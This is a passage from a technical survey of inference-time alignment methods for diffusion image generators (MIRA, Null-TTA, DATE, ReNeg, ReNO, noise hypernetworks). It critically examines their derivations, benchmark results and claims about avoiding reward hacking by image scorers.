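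Even so, the Aesthetic Score took far more steps to rise with the estimated gradient than with the true one, and Tang and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a tenth to keep the runs from diverging. Both hybrids also still need access to the image model's internals. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) searches without gradients, and *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* treats both the generator and the scorer as black boxes and searches only the initial noise.

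## MIRA: keeping the image on the prompt while the score rises

In October 2025, Zhai and colleagues argued that penalising only the noise, as DNO does, cannot keep an image faithful to the prompt. Their method, MIRA (from "mitigating reward hacking"), optimises the same noise trajectory as DNO but adds a term intended to keep the finished images close to those the model would have made without optimisation.

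### Close noise, different images

The argument starts from an observation: Stable Diffusion can turn two almost identical noise arrays into markedly different pictures for the same prompt. Zhai and colleagues state the general claim as Proposition 1, which reads that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in the distribution of images. They measure the second kind of closeness by KL divergence,

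$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big]$$

which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as $p$ produces more of what $q$ rarely would.

The proof replaces the image with a single number and the network with a single weight $\theta$:

$$x_{t-1}=\theta x_t+\epsilon_t$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with spread $\sigma$, and $|\theta|>1$. After $T$ steps from a starting value $z$, the result is Gaussian with mean $\theta^Tz$ and variance $\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)/(\theta^2-1)$. For two starting values $z$ and $z'$, the divergence is therefore

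$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z-z')^2$$

With 50 steps, $\sigma=1$ and starting values 0.1 apart, this comes to about 0.001 for $\theta=1.1$ and 0.5 for $\theta=10$. The proof shows only that the factor in front has no upper limit as $\theta$ grows. For any fixed $\theta$, the divergence shrinks to zero as the two starting values approach each other. A frozen model has fixed weights, so the practical question is how large the factor is for Stable Diffusion, which can't be determined from a toy model.

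Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) provide some independent evidence in *Smooth Diffusion*. For each of 500 prompts, they blended one noise array into another in ten equal steps and measured how much the image changed at each step. If every step changed the image equally, the standard deviation of these changes would be zero. It was 38.6 for Stable Diffusion and 16.5 for a version they had fine-tuned to respond more evenly. So equal steps in noise can change the image by very unequal amounts, although a tenth of the way between two random arrays is not a tiny step.

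The objection only partly applies to DNO. Zhai and colleagues describe DNO as limiting the size of the noise updates, but its penalty only tests whether the noise still has Gaussian statistics. Two independent draws of initial noise for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would both pass that test, even though they typically lie about 181 apart.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise Hypernetworks* that when two distributions of noise pass through the same generator, the KL divergence between the resulting image distributions can't exceed that between the noise distributions. So if the optimised noise for "black duck" were almost Gaussian over many runs, white ducks would be almost as rare as in ordinary use. This guarantee doesn't cover DNO, because DNO tests one trajectory at a time, and a trajectory can have an unremarkable mean and covariance and still be one of the few that produce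 a white duck.

### The loss and its substitute

Write $z^{(0)}$ for the noise before optimisation and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The loss that MIRA sets out to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=-R(x_0,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\theta(x_0\mid z,c)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_0\mid z^{(0)},c)\big]$$

The divergence is intractable for images, so the appendix derives a substitute. It first replaces the final image with the whole path $x_{T-1},\dots,x_0$. Two distributions of paths differ at least as much as the distributions of images at their ends, so the path divergence is an upper bound. Each step of the random sampler is Gaussian, with some mean $\mu_t$ and spread $\sigma_t$:

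$$\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_t\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}$$

The gradient of this with respect to $x_{t-1}$ is $s_t=-(x_{t-1}-\mu_t)/\sigma_t^2$. Statisticians call such a gradient a score function, which has nothing to do with the scorer. The squared term then equals $\sigma_t^2\|s_t\|^2/2$. Zhai and colleagues approximate $s_t$ with the diffusion model's own score function, essentially a rescaled version of the predicted noise. Subtracting the two log-probabilities, and absorbing the ½ into $\beta$, gives the substitute:

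$$D(z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sigma_t^2\big(\|s_t(z^{(0)})\|^2-\|s_t(z)\|^2\big)\Big]$$

MIRA calls this an upper-bound surrogate, but only the move from images to paths gives a bound. $D$ is also an upper bound only if the sampler still adds random noise, $s_t$ is the exact score function of each step, and both terms are computed from the same paths and averaged over many of them.

The experiments break the first condition, because they optimise the whole noise trajectory and so leave nothing random. Each trajectory then yields exactly one image, and the true divergence between two different single images is infinite. Optimising only the initial noise would avoid this, but then every step after the first follows the same rule for $z$ as for $z^{(0)}$, and those terms cancel. What remains of the path divergence is

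$$\frac{\|\mu_T(z)-\mu_T(z^{(0)})\|^2}{2\sigma_T^2}$$

This is a distance between two noise arrays after one denoising step, which is very similar to the kind of noise penalty the paper rejects.

$D$ compares only the lengths of score vectors, so it can also be negative, which a real divergence cannot. The score vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) point in different directions but have the same length, so they contribute nothing. If the vector for the optimised noise is longer, the contribution is negative. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, derive a path penalty for a different input, the empty-prompt embedding. Their penalty is the squared length of the difference between two predictions, so it cannot be negative. Zhai and colleagues report small negative values of $D$ and attribute them to sampling error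 when the true drift is near zero. That may be part of the cause, but the formula allows negative values even without sampling error.

The algorithm is short. The program runs the sampler once from $z^{(0)}$ and stores the sum $S_0=\sum_t\sigma_t^2\|s_t\|^2$. Then, 50 times over, it generates an image from the current noise, computes the same sum $S$ along the new path, and moves the noise to reduce

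$$-R+\beta(S_0-S)$$

Since $S_0$ is a constant, its gradient is zero, and the program maximises $R+\beta S$. The extra term pushes $S$ upwards without a target, even past $S_0$, so nothing in this objective pulls the image back towards the original. MIRA does restrain the search in practice, as the experiments below show, but the derivation doesn't explain why.

### Preference pairs for black-box scorers

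MIRA-DPO is a version for scorers without gradients. It borrows from Direct Preference Optimization, a way of fine-tuning a model on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better. The program draws two noise trajectories, generates an image from each and asks the scorer which is better. With $z_w$ for the winner's noise and $z_l$ for the loser's, it then updates both to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta[D(z_w)-D(z_l)]}\Big)$$

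and repeats, choosing the winner afresh each round.

The scorer only determines which output wins. The direction of each update comes from $D$, which contains no information about what the scorer measures. The loss also falls as $D(z_w)$ rises, so the update pushes the winner away from its starting point, as measured by the same quantity that MIRA uses to keep images close to where they started. In ordinary fine-tuning, the two outputs share the model's weights, so what is learned from one pair can carry over to others, whereas here each trajectory has its own variables.

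The evidence comes from two prompts, "blue pig" and "yellow rabbit", with small JPEG file size as the goal. After 50 steps, DNO's pictures were almost blank, while those from MIRA-DPO still showed the animal. This is too little evidence to tell whether the method works in general.

### Win rates instead of scores

For the main experiments, Zhai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 sampling steps, $\eta=1$ and a guidance scale of 5. One set of prompts asked for each of 45 animals, and two others combined two animals or an animal and an object. On the 45 single animals, the average scores were:

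| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.04 min | 5.37 | 0.278 | 20.4 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Best of 50 | 1.6 min | 6.11 | 0.321 | 21.4 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| MIRA | 5 min | 5.65 | 0.285 | 21.2 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| DNO | 5 min | 9.04 | 0.287 | 25.6 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

MIRA scored below DNO on all five. The MIRA paper doesn't treat this as a failure, because reward hacking also produces high scores. When the prompt asked for a fly, DNO produced an image with a high Aesthetic Score but no fly. The paper therefore favours win rates, the share of prompts for which a judge picks one method's image over another's.

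The judge was usually GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI. It was told to choose the image that did best on the target without compromising the match to the prompt. With lower priority, it was told to avoid images with overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening or unnatural light, and images that were entirely white or black. These faults are typical of over-optimised images, so the list describes reward hacking reasonably well, but it also favours whichever method changes the image less.

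MIRA won between 58% and 80% of comparisons against DNO, depending on the prompts and the scorer. Across all seven rival methods, some of them fine-tuned models, it won at least 60% of comparisons in 55 of 63 match-ups. It fell below half only once, with 46.5% against DyMO, another inference-time method. With the Aesthetic Score as the target, MIRA won 60% of comparisons against plain Stable Diffusion, while DNO won 42%. The judge therefore usually chose the unoptimised image over DNO's, which helps to explain why MIRA beat DNO in 80% of comparisons on the same task.

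People agreed with GPT-4o about that task. In an online study with 100 anonymous volunteers and 50 images, MIRA won 80.30% of comparisons against DNO, with "neither/both" counting as half a win. The volunteers were asked which image they would personally prefer to get, given their own trade-off between looks and faithfulness to the prompt, so the question did not steer them as GPT-4o's instructions might have. On SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 more varied prompts and HPSv2 as the target, MIRA's win rate was only 55.75%. A lead that small could depend on the choice of prompts.

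### Comparing at unequal scores

Two further measurements support the claim that MIRA's images drift less. In the Aesthetic Score runs, MIRA's average CLIP score was 26.0, against 23.0 for DNO. MIRA's images were also closer to a reference set of 900 ordinary images, with a CMMD (a distance between two sets of images) of 0.063, against 0.281 for DNO. But MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score by only 0.28, while DNO raised it by 3.68, and a method that barely changes its images will stay close to the originals.

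In the fine-tuning experiments in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar reward hacking once they reached comparable rewards. MIRA's $\beta$ may likewise mainly slow the rise in reward. When Zhai and colleagues raised $\beta$ in the darkness runs, the reward fell and the CLIP score rose, and they note that stopping early has the same effect.

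The comparison is fairer for brightness and darkness, where MIRA achieved 87% and 84% of DNO's gain. GPT-4o still preferred MIRA's images for 78% and 64% of the single-animal prompts. This is the best evidence that MIRA does more than slow the search down, though most of the damage to DNO's images may happen during the last part of its gain.

For the scorers trained on human ratings, best-of-N is harder to beat than DNO. Choosing the best of 50 images gave higher scores than MIRA on all three, in a third of the time. When both methods had equal time and the target was the Aesthetic Score, GPT-4o picked MIRA for 24 of 45 prompts (53%). Against DAS, which steers several candidates in parallel, MIRA won only 38%. But when the target was brightness or darkness, MIRA won at least 73% against every sampling method, presumably because the model rarely produces very bright or dark pictures by chance.

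DNO's penalty deserves more credit than it gets in MIRA's argument, because it reduced drift in Tang and colleagues' own tests, even at nearly equal rewards. Kim and colleagues later reran DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the target. Of the three held-out scores, HPSv2 rose from 0.279 to 0.290 and ImageReward from 0.34 to 0.40, while the Aesthetic Score fell from 5.23 to 5.08. That drop is mild compared with the failures in the darkness runs, where DNO produced an almost black picture from a request for a white cat.

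Better noise constraints may also close much of the gap. Hwang and colleagues report that their frequency-based penalty, which doesn't use the image, prevented reward hacking when they optimised for aesthetics. The same group's projected-gradient method also avoided a fall in the held-out score. Both results come from one-step generators and rely on automatic scorers, so they don't overturn the human evaluation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they make it hard to accept Zhai and colleagues' claim that regularising the noise is "fundamentally insufficient".

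## Null-TTA: changing the empty-prompt embedding

MIRA and the newer noise constraints all try to stop an optimiser from misusing the noise. In November 2025, Kim and colleagues proposed instead optimising the null-text embedding, which guidance uses in place of a prompt. They presented the method, called Null-TTA (null-text test-time alignment), at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They argue that because noise has no structure, an optimiser can raise a score with meaningless patterns. A text encoder's output space is organised by meaning, so changes there should alter the picture coherently. They say that this "prevents reward hacking", a strong claim that their experiments partly test.

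### An idea from photo editing

Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, wanted to edit a real photograph by changing a few words in its caption. The model must first be able to reproduce the photograph from the caption. Running DDIM backwards from the photograph with a guidance scale of 1 gives a noise array and a whole path $x_T^*,\dots,x_0^*$ between noise and image. But sampling from that noise with the usual scale of 7.5 drifts off the path, because guidance magnifies the small error in each step. Mokady and colleagues correct the drift by optimising the null-text embedding at each step:

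$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\;\big\|x^*_{t-1}-x_{t-1}(x_t,\varnothing_t,c)\big\|^2$$

On 100 captioned photographs, optimising a separate empty-prompt embedding for each step came close to the best reconstruction that the model's encoder and decoder allow. Optimising a single embedding for all steps converged with difficulty. Optimising the prompt embedding instead reproduced the photographs about as well, but editing them by changing their captions then worked poorly, because one or a few tokens had encoded much of the picture.

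The null-text embedding has this much influence because guidance gives the empty-prompt prediction a large negative weight. In Ho and Salimans' version of the formula, this weight is $-\omega$, which is −6.5 at a scale of 7.5. Kim and colleagues call the embedding an anchor because guidance calculates the prompt's effect relative to the empty-prompt prediction. In the earlier example, predictions of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it gave 0.95. If a changed embedding moves the 0.2 to 0.25, the result drops to 0.625, even though the prompt and its prediction are unchanged.

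If the 0.2 moves all the way to 0.3, the result is 0.3 and guidance has no effect. Something close to this happens in photo editing. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) skips the optimisation and replaces the null-text embedding with the prompt embedding, on the grounds that the two give nearly the same prediction once the null-text embedding is optimised. This probably explains why Mokady and colleagues could reproduce a photograph even with a random caption. It also means an optimiser can weaken the prompt's influence without changing the prompt.

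### Deriving the objective

Null-TTA replaces the target photograph with a scorer. Write $\varnothing'$ for the changed embedding and $x_{0:T}$ for the whole path from noise to image. Kim and colleagues start from the average score minus a divergence from the original model:

$$\max_{\varnothing'}\;\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}[R(x_0)]-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x_{0:T},\varnothing')\,\big\|\,p(x_{0:T},\varnothing)\big]$$

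The derivation treats the empty-prompt embedding as a Gaussian variable with spread $\sigma_\varnothing$, centred on $\varnothing'$ or $\varnothing$, although the program never samples embeddings. The initial noise has the same distribution in both cases, so its term cancels, leaving one term for each sampling step and one for the embedding.

Each sampling step is Gaussian, as in MIRA's derivation, with a mean that depends on the predicted noise. The divergence is the squared distance between the two means, divided by twice the variance. With $a_t=\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}$ and a variance of $1-a_t$, it becomes

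$$w_t\,\|\tilde\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing')-\tilde\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\|^2,\qquad w_t=\frac{1-a_t}{2a_t(1-\alpha_t)}$$

The prompt's prediction is the same on both sides of the difference, so it cancels, leaving the change in the empty-prompt prediction multiplied by $s-1$. At a scale of $s=7.5$, the penalty therefore multiplies the square of that change by about 42. The term for the embedding itself is $\|\varnothing'-\varnothing\|^2/2\sigma_\varnothing^2$.

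The average score is still a problem, because computing it would mean finishing the image many times from each step. The program instead scores the sampler's current guess at the clean image, $\hat x_0$, with the guided prediction in the formula. At step $t$ it maximises

$$\lambda_1R\big(\hat x_0(x_t,\varnothing')\big)-\lambda_2w_t\,\|\tilde\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing')-\tilde\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\|^2-\frac{\lambda_2}{2\sigma_\varnothing^2}\|\varnothing'-\varnothing\|^2$$

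The gradient then passes through the network at only one sampling step, whereas DNO has to work back through all of them. This is less accurate, because early guesses are blurry and the scorers were trained on finished pictures. Zhang and colleagues say this kind of one-step approximation is often flawed.

### Inner steps and a search

To allow for the blurry guesses, Null-TTA spends little effort early and more later. After $k$ sampling steps, the number of gradient steps on the embedding is

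$$N=n_{\min}+\big\lfloor\min(1.008^k-1,\,1)\,(n_{\max}-n_{\min})\big\rfloor$$

with $n_{\min}=5$. For $n_{\max}=25$ and 100 sampling steps, that means 5 gradient steps at the start, 14 halfway through and 25 near the end, or roughly 1,500 per image. The embedding carries over from one sampling step to the next.

The same growth factor weakens both penalties, because the program multiplies $\lambda_2$ by $\max(2-1.008^k,0)$. The multiplier reaches zero at $k=87$, so the last 13 sampling steps have no penalty, when optimisation is most intensive. Steps that late can hardly change the composition, but they can still change fine texture, where one would expect to find patterns that only a scorer responds to.

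After each round of optimisation, Null-TTA runs a greedy search. It draws three candidates for $x_{t-1}$, each with fresh noise, estimates the clean image from each, and keeps the candidate whose estimate scores highest. Null-TTA therefore selects the noise, though it doesn't optimise it by gradient ascent, and the divergence penalty doesn't account for that selection.

### The PickScore experiment

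The rerun of DNO described in the previous section was part of a comparison that Kim and colleagues made on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts from the HPSv2 dataset and averages over three random seeds. With PickScore as the target and $n_{\max}=55$, the results were:

| Scorer | No optimisation | DNO | DAS | Null-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (target) | 0.218 | 0.289 | 0.258 | 0.315 |
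| ImageReward | 0.339 | 0.396 | 0.871 | 0.946 |
| HPSv2 | 0.279 | 0.290 | 0.289 | 0.294 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.232 | 5.075 | 5.382 | 5.431 |

Null-TTA came first on all four scores. Its large lead over DNO was in ImageReward, which DNO barely changed. DAS raised ImageReward nearly as much as Null-TTA did, but raised PickScore much less.

The PickScore gain is large enough to warrant caution. With scores multiplied by 100, it is 9.7 points, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 were 1.6 points apart in Zhang and colleagues' test. Under PickScore's training rule, a 9.7-point lead predicts that a person would choose the optimised image more than 99.99% of the time. Human taste isn't that predictable, so PickScore isn't a reliable measure of preference for gains this large. The same applies to DNO's gain of 7.1 points.

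Kim and colleagues varied $n_{\max}$ from 25 to 115 and plotted the target score, either the Aesthetic Score or HPSv2, against a held-out score, either PickScore or ImageReward. The held-out scores fell only slightly as the target score rose, and Null-TTA's curves lay beyond the frontier formed by the five rival methods. But each rival was plotted at only one setting. DNO can also stop early, and the plots don't show what its held-out scores would have been at a lower target score.

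Null-TTA was also faster than DNO and used less memory. On one NVIDIA L40S graphics card, it took 8 minutes 40 seconds per image to reach an HPSv2 score of 0.375, while DNO took 19 minutes 38 seconds. It used 17.6 GB of memory, compared with DNO's 20.4 GB. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the gradient passing only through the cross-attention layers. That can't be quite right, because those layers are spread through the network and the gradient has to travel back through most of it to reach them. The more likely reason is that Null-TTA differentiates one sampling step at a time.

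### How much the search contributes

In a separate ablation with HPSv2 as the target and $n_{\max}=25$, Kim and colleagues varied the number of candidates in the greedy search, where one candidate means no search.

| Candidates per step | HPSv2 (target) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.279 | 0.332 |
| 1 | 0.339 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.741 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.684 |
| 50 | 0.351 | 0.671 |

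Changing the embedding accounts for about 90% of the HPSv2 gain at the default of three candidates, but only about 60% of the ImageReward gain. DNO does not search over candidates, so part of Null-TTA's advantage on held-out scorers may come from the search rather than the embedding. The search probably doesn't explain most of that advantage, because it added 0.16 here and the gap to DNO in the PickScore experiment was 0.55. A run with the search and an unchanged embedding would have shown how much the search contributes on its own.

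### DATE and ReNeg

Two related methods also change embeddings. Na, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, update the prompt embedding during sampling. Their method, DATE, also scores the one-step guess $\hat x_0$, but takes only one gradient step per update. If the embedding may move by at most $\rho$ and the score is roughly linear over that distance, the best move is straight along the gradient:

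$$c_{\text{new}}=c+\rho\,\frac{\nabla_cR(\hat x_0)}{\|\nabla_cR(\hat x_0)\|}$$

DATE uses $\rho=0.5$. By default, each update starts from the previous embedding, so several updates can move further than $\rho$ from the original prompt's embedding, and a separate penalty discourages this. In one example, the unchanged embedding for a prompt about "a man" produced two men, and DATE corrected the number.

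DATE is far faster than Null-TTA. With ImageReward as the target, updating at 5 of 50 sampling steps raised the score from 0.21 to 0.48 and took about 7 seconds per image, compared with 5 for plain sampling. Updating at every step raised it to 1.30 and took 23 seconds. The extra updates did not improve the match to the prompt as measured by CLIP, which was 0.322 in both cases. Updates in the middle and late steps helped more than early ones, which supports the schedule in Null-TTA.

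*ReNeg* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns its embedding beforehand. It starts from the null-text embedding and trains it on 10,000 prompts to raise HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, while keeping the network's weights frozen. The same learned negative embedding is then used for every prompt. It adds no time to generation, since guidance needs an embedding in that place anyway. It also works in other models that share the text encoder, including some that make video. On the HPSv2 test prompts, the average HPSv2.1 score was 25.2 with the empty prompt, 26.8 with a handwritten negative prompt and 31.1 with the learned embedding.

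Li and colleagues add an optional refinement of up to ten more steps for a particular prompt, which brought the score to 31.9. They draw new noise at each of these steps, so the refined embedding belongs to the prompt and can serve for many images. DATE and Null-TTA, by contrast, compute theirs for one image and start afresh for the next. (Peng and colleagues' safety method also changes the prompt embedding, but together with the noise.)

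### Does a space of meanings prevent reward hacking?

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. The null-text embedding therefore has 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the initial noise, and an optimiser can set them to any values. Only a tiny fraction of the possible embeddings correspond to actual text. The network was never trained on the others, so Tang and colleagues' explanation of why improbable noise causes problems also applies to improbable embeddings.

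When Li and colleagues used ReNeg's learned embedding as an ordinary prompt, the pictures had muted colours and no clear content. The embedding works well as something to steer away from, but it doesn't seem to mean anything. Na and colleagues compared DATE's updates for different images of the same prompt and found that their directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.05. An update that expressed a better reading of the prompt would probably help other images of that prompt too, so these updates look more like adjustments for one particular picture. This also weakens Kim and colleagues' claim that Null-TTA steers the model's whole distribution and not just a sample, because Null-TTA also fits the embedding to a single path.

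DATE's results also show that optimising an embedding for one score can make others worse. When DATE targeted the Aesthetic Score, that score rose from 5.38 to 5.58, but ImageReward fell from 0.213 to 0.191, and the CLIP score and PickScore fell slightly. In Zhang and colleagues' common test with HPSv2 as the target, both DATE and ReNeg had lower CLIP scores than the plain model on the HPSv2 prompts.

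Null-TTA's penalties may therefore matter as much as the space it searches. With HPSv2 as the target, making both penalties five times stronger raised ImageReward from 0.74 to 0.79, and making both five times weaker lowered it to 0.64. When Kim and colleagues weakened only the penalty on the embedding fivefold, ImageReward fell to 0.30, below the unoptimised model's 0.33. This last result is odd, because the run with both penalties weakened had the same penalty on the embedding and a weaker one on the predictions, so it should have done worse, but it did much better. Taken alone, the 0.30 would contradict the claim that the embedding space is enough protection, but the scores may vary a good deal between runs, in which case the search ablation is less certain too.

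The held-out scores show that, on average, Null-TTA avoids the crudest failures. In the PickScore experiment, ImageReward scores also rose, which would be unlikely if the pictures had turned into patterns that only PickScore rewards. ImageReward is the only one of the four scorers not built on CLIP. The rise in HPSv2 is weaker evidence because HPSv2 and PickScore are both built on CLIP. All three preference models were trained on people's comparisons of images, so they could share a bias towards, for example, strong colours and dense detail. None was trained on pictures optimised to raise a score. Na and colleagues found a moderate correlation between ImageReward and PickScore on 1,000 ordinary images, so some of the rise in ImageReward would be expected from the rise in PickScore alone.

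These four scorers also rate one image at a time, so a method that gave every user nearly the same attractive picture for a prompt could still do well on all of them. Kim and colleagues count such a loss of variety among the harms of reward hacking.

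## ReNO and noise hypernetworks: optimising noise for one-step generators

DNO and Null-TTA both take minutes per image, mainly because they work with generators that need 50 or 100 steps. Some newer generators need only one. Developers make them by distillation, training a copy of a diffusion model to produce in one step roughly what the original produces in dozens. SD-Turbo is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and SDXL-Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) optimises the initial noise of such models and takes 20 to 50 seconds per image. A year later, the same group trained a network to predict better noise directly, which cut the time to less than a second.

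### One network pass to differentiate

With a single step, the finished image is $x_0=M_\theta(x_T,c)$, and the long chain rule from the first section shrinks to one matrix, $J_1$, which describes how the image changes with the noise:

$$\nabla_{x_T}R=J_1^\top\,\nabla_{x_0}R$$

SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo generate an image in one step without classifier-free guidance, so each noise update requires backpropagating through one network evaluation, compared with a hundred for 50 guided steps. There are also no intermediate sampling states to store or recompute.

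The gradient is also more stable with one step. Over 50 steps, the program multiplies 50 matrices, so small distortions compound. The gradient in some direction would grow 117-fold if each matrix stretched it by 10%, or fall to half a percent of its original size if each shrank it by 10%. One-step generation also lets the scorer rate the finished picture instead of the blurry guesses that Null-TTA has to use. Hwang and colleagues similarly attribute ReNO's success to the fact that, with one step, it is much clearer what image a given noise array will become.

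Eyring and colleagues compared ReNO with DOODL on 150 prompts, using the CLIP score as the target for both. DOODL, running on the 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1, took 20 minutes per image and 40 GB of memory, and raised the CLIP score by 0.03. ReNO, running on the one-step SD-Turbo, took 10 seconds and 10 GB, and raised it by 0.12. The number of steps is the obvious reason for the 120-fold difference in time, but it may not explain the whole difference in scores, because the two methods also use different update rules.

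### How ReNO works

ReNO adds up several scorers $R_i$ with weights $\lambda_i$ and includes a penalty on the length of the noise:

$$\max_{x_T}\;\sum_i\lambda_iR_i\big(M_\theta(x_T,c),y\big)+0.01\,K(x_T),\qquad K(x_T)=(d-1)\log\|x_T\|-\tfrac12\|x_T\|^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the noise array. Up to a constant, $K$ is the log-probability of a Gaussian array having a given length, as in Ben-Hamu and colleagues' penalty. For 16,384 entries, $K$ peaks at a length of 128. Stretching the array to 129 lowers the combined score by only 0.01 points, but stretching it to 138 lowers it by about one point. Like other penalties on length alone, $K$ is unaffected by patterns in the noise.

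Each of the 50 iterations generates an image, scores it and computes the gradient. The program clips the gradient to a length of at most 0.1, multiplies it by a learning rate of 5 and adds 0.9 times the previous update. At the end it returns the image with the highest combined score from the run, so the result cannot score below the starting image.

Eyring and colleagues say that clipping stops the noise from changing enough to produce a completely different picture, but it doesn't guarantee this. If all the updates pointed the same way, the noise could move by about 200, more than the typical distance of 181 between two independent draws. In their examples, though, the optimised images kept many details of the originals. They also tested a crude scorer that rewarded one colour channel and penalised the other two. The car changed colour first, then the background began to change, but the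 image did not become a single flat colour.

They used four scorers in the hope that an image that exploits a flaw in one would not fool the others. The weights are 1 for ImageReward, 5 for HPSv2 (in its later version 2.1), 0.05 for PickScore and 1 for the CLIP score. They tried each scorer alone on SD-Turbo and measured how often objects had the requested colours, using the benchmark T2I-CompBench:

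| Scorer optimised | Colour accuracy | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 5.65 |
| CLIP score | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.64 | 5.75 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 5.70 |

ImageReward alone produces almost all of the gain in colour accuracy, and the other scorers mainly preserve the images' appearance. Part of its lead may be an artefact of the benchmark, which checks colours by querying a version of BLIP, the model ImageReward is built on.

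A further experiment left each scorer out of the optimisation in turn and measured how much its score still rose. On SD-Turbo, ImageReward rose by 0.69, HPSv2 by 0.044, PickScore by 1.2 and the CLIP score by 0.033. Multiplied by their weights, these gains are 0.69, 0.22, 0.06 and 0.03, so ImageReward accounts for most of the sum. Its rise is also the best evidence against reward hacking here, because the three scorers optimised in that run all use CLIP, and ImageReward still rose for 90% of the images.

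### The 2024 results and what followed

The main test was GenEval, a benchmark of about 550 prompts for simple scenes, in which an object detector checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. ReNO raised SD-Turbo's average from 0.49 to 0.62. The score for prompts with two objects rose from 0.51 to 0.82 and the score for counting from 0.38 to 0.60, but the score for position rose only from 0.07 to 0.12. FLUX-schnell's average rose from 0.64 to 0.72, above the scores Eyring and colleagues list for Stable Diffusion 3 (0.68) and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (0.67). For FLUX-schnell, they optimised the noise using one step, then ran the same model on it for four steps.

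Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also compared images for about 1,000 longer prompts. They preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in 77% of comparisons, and to SDXL with 50 steps in more than 60%. They also preferred HyperSDXL, another one-step model, with ReNO to the largest Stable Diffusion 3 model in 54% of comparisons. The preference was stronger for looks than for faithfulness to the prompt.

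These results are out of date as a ranking of models. SANA-Sprint, a 2025 one-step model with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 0.70 on GenEval in 0.2 seconds without optimisation, while HyperSDXL reached 0.65 after 50 seconds of ReNO. ReNO still helps newer models, but much of the benefit comes from trying many images. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring and colleagues compared ReNO with choosing the best of 50 images by the same combined score. Best-of-50 reached 0.60 on SD-Turbo and 0.79 on SANA-Sprint, while ReNO reached 0.63 and 0.81. Selection therefore delivered about four-fifths of ReNO's gain in half the time, without gradients.

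Later work has focused on ReNO's weak noise penalty and its need for differentiable scorers. Hwang and Sung's projected gradient, described earlier, addresses the penalty. Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, address non-differentiable scorers such as object counters and text readers. A count usually stays the same when the noise changes slightly, so an estimated gradient is often zero. When it isn't, an estimate from a few trials can be wrong enough to push the noise to an improbable length and ruin the picture. Their method averages scores over a neighbourhood of the current noise that starts wide and then narrows, and it updates the noise's direction and length separately. In a two-dimensional test with estimated gradients, ReNO's penalty left the samples crowded into part of the high-scoring region, while the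 new method covered all of it.

### Learning the correction in advance

ReNO starts from nothing for each image, even if it has just improved a thousand similar ones. A noise hypernetwork does the work once, during training. It is a network $f_\phi$ that reads the initial noise and the prompt and outputs a correction:

$$\hat x_T=x_T+f_\phi(x_T,c)$$

The frozen generator then makes the image from $\hat x_T$. Researchers call this amortisation because the compute used for training is spread over all later images.

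The training objective comes from an ideal distribution of noise, in which draws that lead to well-rated images are more common. With $p_0$ for the Gaussian distribution, it is

$$p^*(x_T)\propto p_0(x_T)\,e^{R(M_\theta(x_T,c),\,y)}$$

Matching this distribution as closely as possible in KL divergence means maximising the average score minus the divergence of the corrected noise from $p_0$. That divergence is

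$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\|f_\phi\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,J-\log|\det(I+J)|\Big]$$

where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the correction changes with the input noise. The determinant is too expensive to compute, so Eyring and colleagues drop everything after the first term and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\|f_\phi(x_T,c)\|^2-R\big(M_\theta(x_T+f_\phi(x_T,c),c),y\big)\Big]$$

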